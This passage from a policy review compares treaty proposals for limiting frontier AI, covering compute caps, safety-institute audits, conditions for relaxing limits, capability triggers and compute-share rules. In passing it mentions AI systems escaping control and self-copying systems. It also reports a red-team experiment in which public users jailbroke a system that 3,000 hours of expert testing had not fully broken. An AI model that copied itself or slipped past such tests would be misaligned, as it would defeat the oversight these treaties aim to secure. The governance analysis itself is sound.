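The recommendations contain no voting rule, though one would matter when the institutes are unsure whether a model is too dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but governments have to pause development only if the institutes determine that it does. In many cases the institutes might be sure of neither. They could find no dangerous behaviour and still doubt their tests, since the UK's institute has stated that such tests can't certify a system as safe. The treaty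 should specify whether a project continues while the institutes are undecided.

The network also has a membership problem. When the proposal appeared in 2025, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. Security rules may also prevent an institute from closely examining models developed abroad. The review therefore suggests that institutes accept each other's results. An American institute would then judge American models and a Chinese body would judge Chinese ones, so each government would have to trust the other's examiners. A joint team, as in MIRI's draft, would be slower and more intrusive, but it wouldn't require that trust.

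### When to relax the limits

Most of these proposals concentrate on when to tighten a limit. Finke asks when the parties should raise it, assuming an agreement between the NATO countries and China with a compute cap like MIRI's. He judges possible conditions for raising the cap mainly by accuracy, verifiability and sovereignty. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the risks have fallen, and verifiable if there is no doubt about whether it has been met. Sovereignty matters because states want a way out if their own view of the risks changes. Finke also considers precedent, but gives it the least weight.

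| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and preparation have progressed enough | High | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are Finke's own judgements. The most accurate condition in this list is also the hardest to verify, which is a familiar trade-off. A government that wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents to manipulate the record. A fixed period is easy to check but has little to do with safety, and developers could spend it preparing to expand as soon as it ended.

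One way to judge progress is to ask a council of experts. The council might estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and approve a higher cap once the agreement no longer made much difference. Finke gives two reasons a state might reject the council's decision. They may worry about different dangers, such as unemployment for the state and AI systems escaping control for the council. Or they may agree on the dangers but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. More expertise wouldn't settle the second kind of disagreement, and states that foresee it may refuse to join.

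The parties could give the council a narrower task, such as deciding whether a system passes an agreed safety test, but that test could still mislead them. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

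Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions for relaxing the cap later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose them. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. An extension seems to require agreement as well, so a government that wanted looser limits could reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire. Under MIRI's draft, the cap stays in place if the parties disagree about raising it.

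A state could also withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. Four months is roughly the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre. If no such country existed, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

| Proposal | What the text fixes | Who can change the limit | Vote |
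|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Starting thresholds of 10^24 and 10^21 FLOP | A future agency | Not specified |
| Forum outline | A daily rise and the method of counting | An expert board, but only downwards | A vote of the board, with no stated majority |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A duty to audit models above a threshold | Safety institutes | Not specified |
| Finke | A five-year term | The parties, advised by a new organisation | All parties, or possibly a chosen group |

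### Limits based on capability

Drafters could avoid much of this by limiting what AI systems can do. Finke suggests, for example, restricting systems that can copy themselves without help, carry out serious cyberattacks alone or do a large share of today's mental work. Such a limit wouldn't loosen as training became cheaper, and it would apply equally to distilled models and models that use a lot of inference compute. It might also not need conditions for relaxing it, because it would describe the danger directly. Finke still prefers a compute cap, since nobody has defined capability levels that developers can't game.

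A capability limit depends on tests that developers can run only after training, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why this may be too late. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so anyone can copy them, and a state that deleted every copy could not prove it to its rivals. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but can then run it on a few, so governments that missed the training run would have to monitor small clusters everywhere.

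Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. They want a compute threshold to trigger a pause, and capability tests to help set that threshold. Whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than any before it, an expert panel could lower the threshold. For instance, if the earlier record was 10^25 FLOP and the new one was 2 × 10^24, the panel could divide the threshold by five.

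This is a good way to deal with drift, because the panel would measure progress instead of guessing at a yearly rate. But distillation could distort the measurement. If the student in step B matched a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the panel would see a hundredfold saving and might lower the threshold for everyone, even though developers without a strong teacher would have gained no such saving. The panel would need separate records for models trained with and without teachers.

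A capability trigger can also apply to the next model. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post, would require companies to spend a quarter of their compute on safety once models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The share would rise as models improved further. The post starts from GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169 and was the strongest public model when hackers stole roughly $3 billion to $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2026. It assumes that every five points double the danger, and it compares the theft with the worst nuclear accident, which cost about $700 billion. The implied score for equal damage is

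169 + 5 × log₂(700/6) ≈ 203,

or about 208 with the lower estimate of the theft. The post admits that the doubling assumption is heavily simplified. The exact figure deserves little confidence, but companies would know the duty in advance and could prepare for it.

The risk is that one new model could jump well past the trigger before the duty applied. A treaty would also depend on whoever maintains the index, because changing the tests could move the legal threshold without a vote. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) similarly calls for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Capability tests seem well suited to such warnings if the parties agree on the consequences beforehand and keep a compute limit for the first dangerous model.

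### Limits on shares of compute

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, a company cuts this share from 64% to 19% and moves most of the freed compute to customers. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. Governments would use that year to agree on something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

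A cap set as a share of a company's total compute is easy to state, but it allows more compute as the company grows. If the total grew fourfold in a year, 15% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, close to what the company in the example used before the cap.

The definition also needs judgement. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety, and concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. AI systems and staff would classify each job, the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. They think stronger auditing could keep the error near 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%.

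The scheme handles distillation within a company quite well. Each log entry for running a model records whether the output is used for training, and if it is, the compute counts towards the cap. An outside company that trains on the same outputs is harder to catch. Dean and Larsen list the use of external compute among the loopholes that worry them most.

A treaty could instead require a minimum share of compute for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares sources for that compute. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers leaves their dates unchanged. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking compute from customers lowers the chance to 51%, though these figures depend on the model's assumptions. The more useful result for treaty drafters is that committing to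 a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless that research also makes AI more capable. This supports writing a fixed share into the treaty, but safety research may often make AI more capable, which is why Dean and Larsen count mixed work as capability research.

Capability limits and delays on using new models also depend on knowing how developers use their compute. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a developer could evade nearly any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Audited records of compute use are therefore worth having whichever definition the parties choose.

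### The lawyers' proposals

International lawyers took up the subject in late 2026. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings require urgent international legal action. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. A day later, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they added that states can restrict the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

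Even good verification leaves some doubt, and governments must decide how much to accept. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a security policy site, American and Soviet negotiators disagreed over how many inspections a nuclear test ban should include, which were needed because instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each side's number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty was acceptable. The treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests. AI negotiators might likewise agree to ban large training runs and leave out the small ones that are hardest to detect.

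### The sample project under these proposals

| Proposal | Step A: fine-tuning an open model | Step B: training a student | Step C: 100 times the inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Illegal, because the open model is above the cap | The student is below the cap, but using the teacher is illegal | Safeguards required, because the student is above the lower threshold |
| Forum outline | About 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP | About 5.01 × 10^26 FLOP | Unclear |
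| Scholefield and colleagues | Depends on the institutes' threshold | Depends on whether they count the teacher | Covered only if they add other measures |
| Larsen and Dean | Counts towards the company's share | Counts, as does generating the outputs | Counts if the answers help to improve AI |

Step C is unclear under the forum outline because the outline's definition covers any computation with a history, including running the student. A literal reading would put every answer the student gave above 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The outline is plainly about training runs, so drafters who borrow the definition should restrict it to those.

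Under the share limit, step C counts if the company uses the student's answers for capability research, but not if it sells the same answers to customers, who could then use them for their own research. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters, which governments would already monitor under a treaty like MIRI's. If so, inspectors could at least see step C happening, even where no limit yet applied to it.
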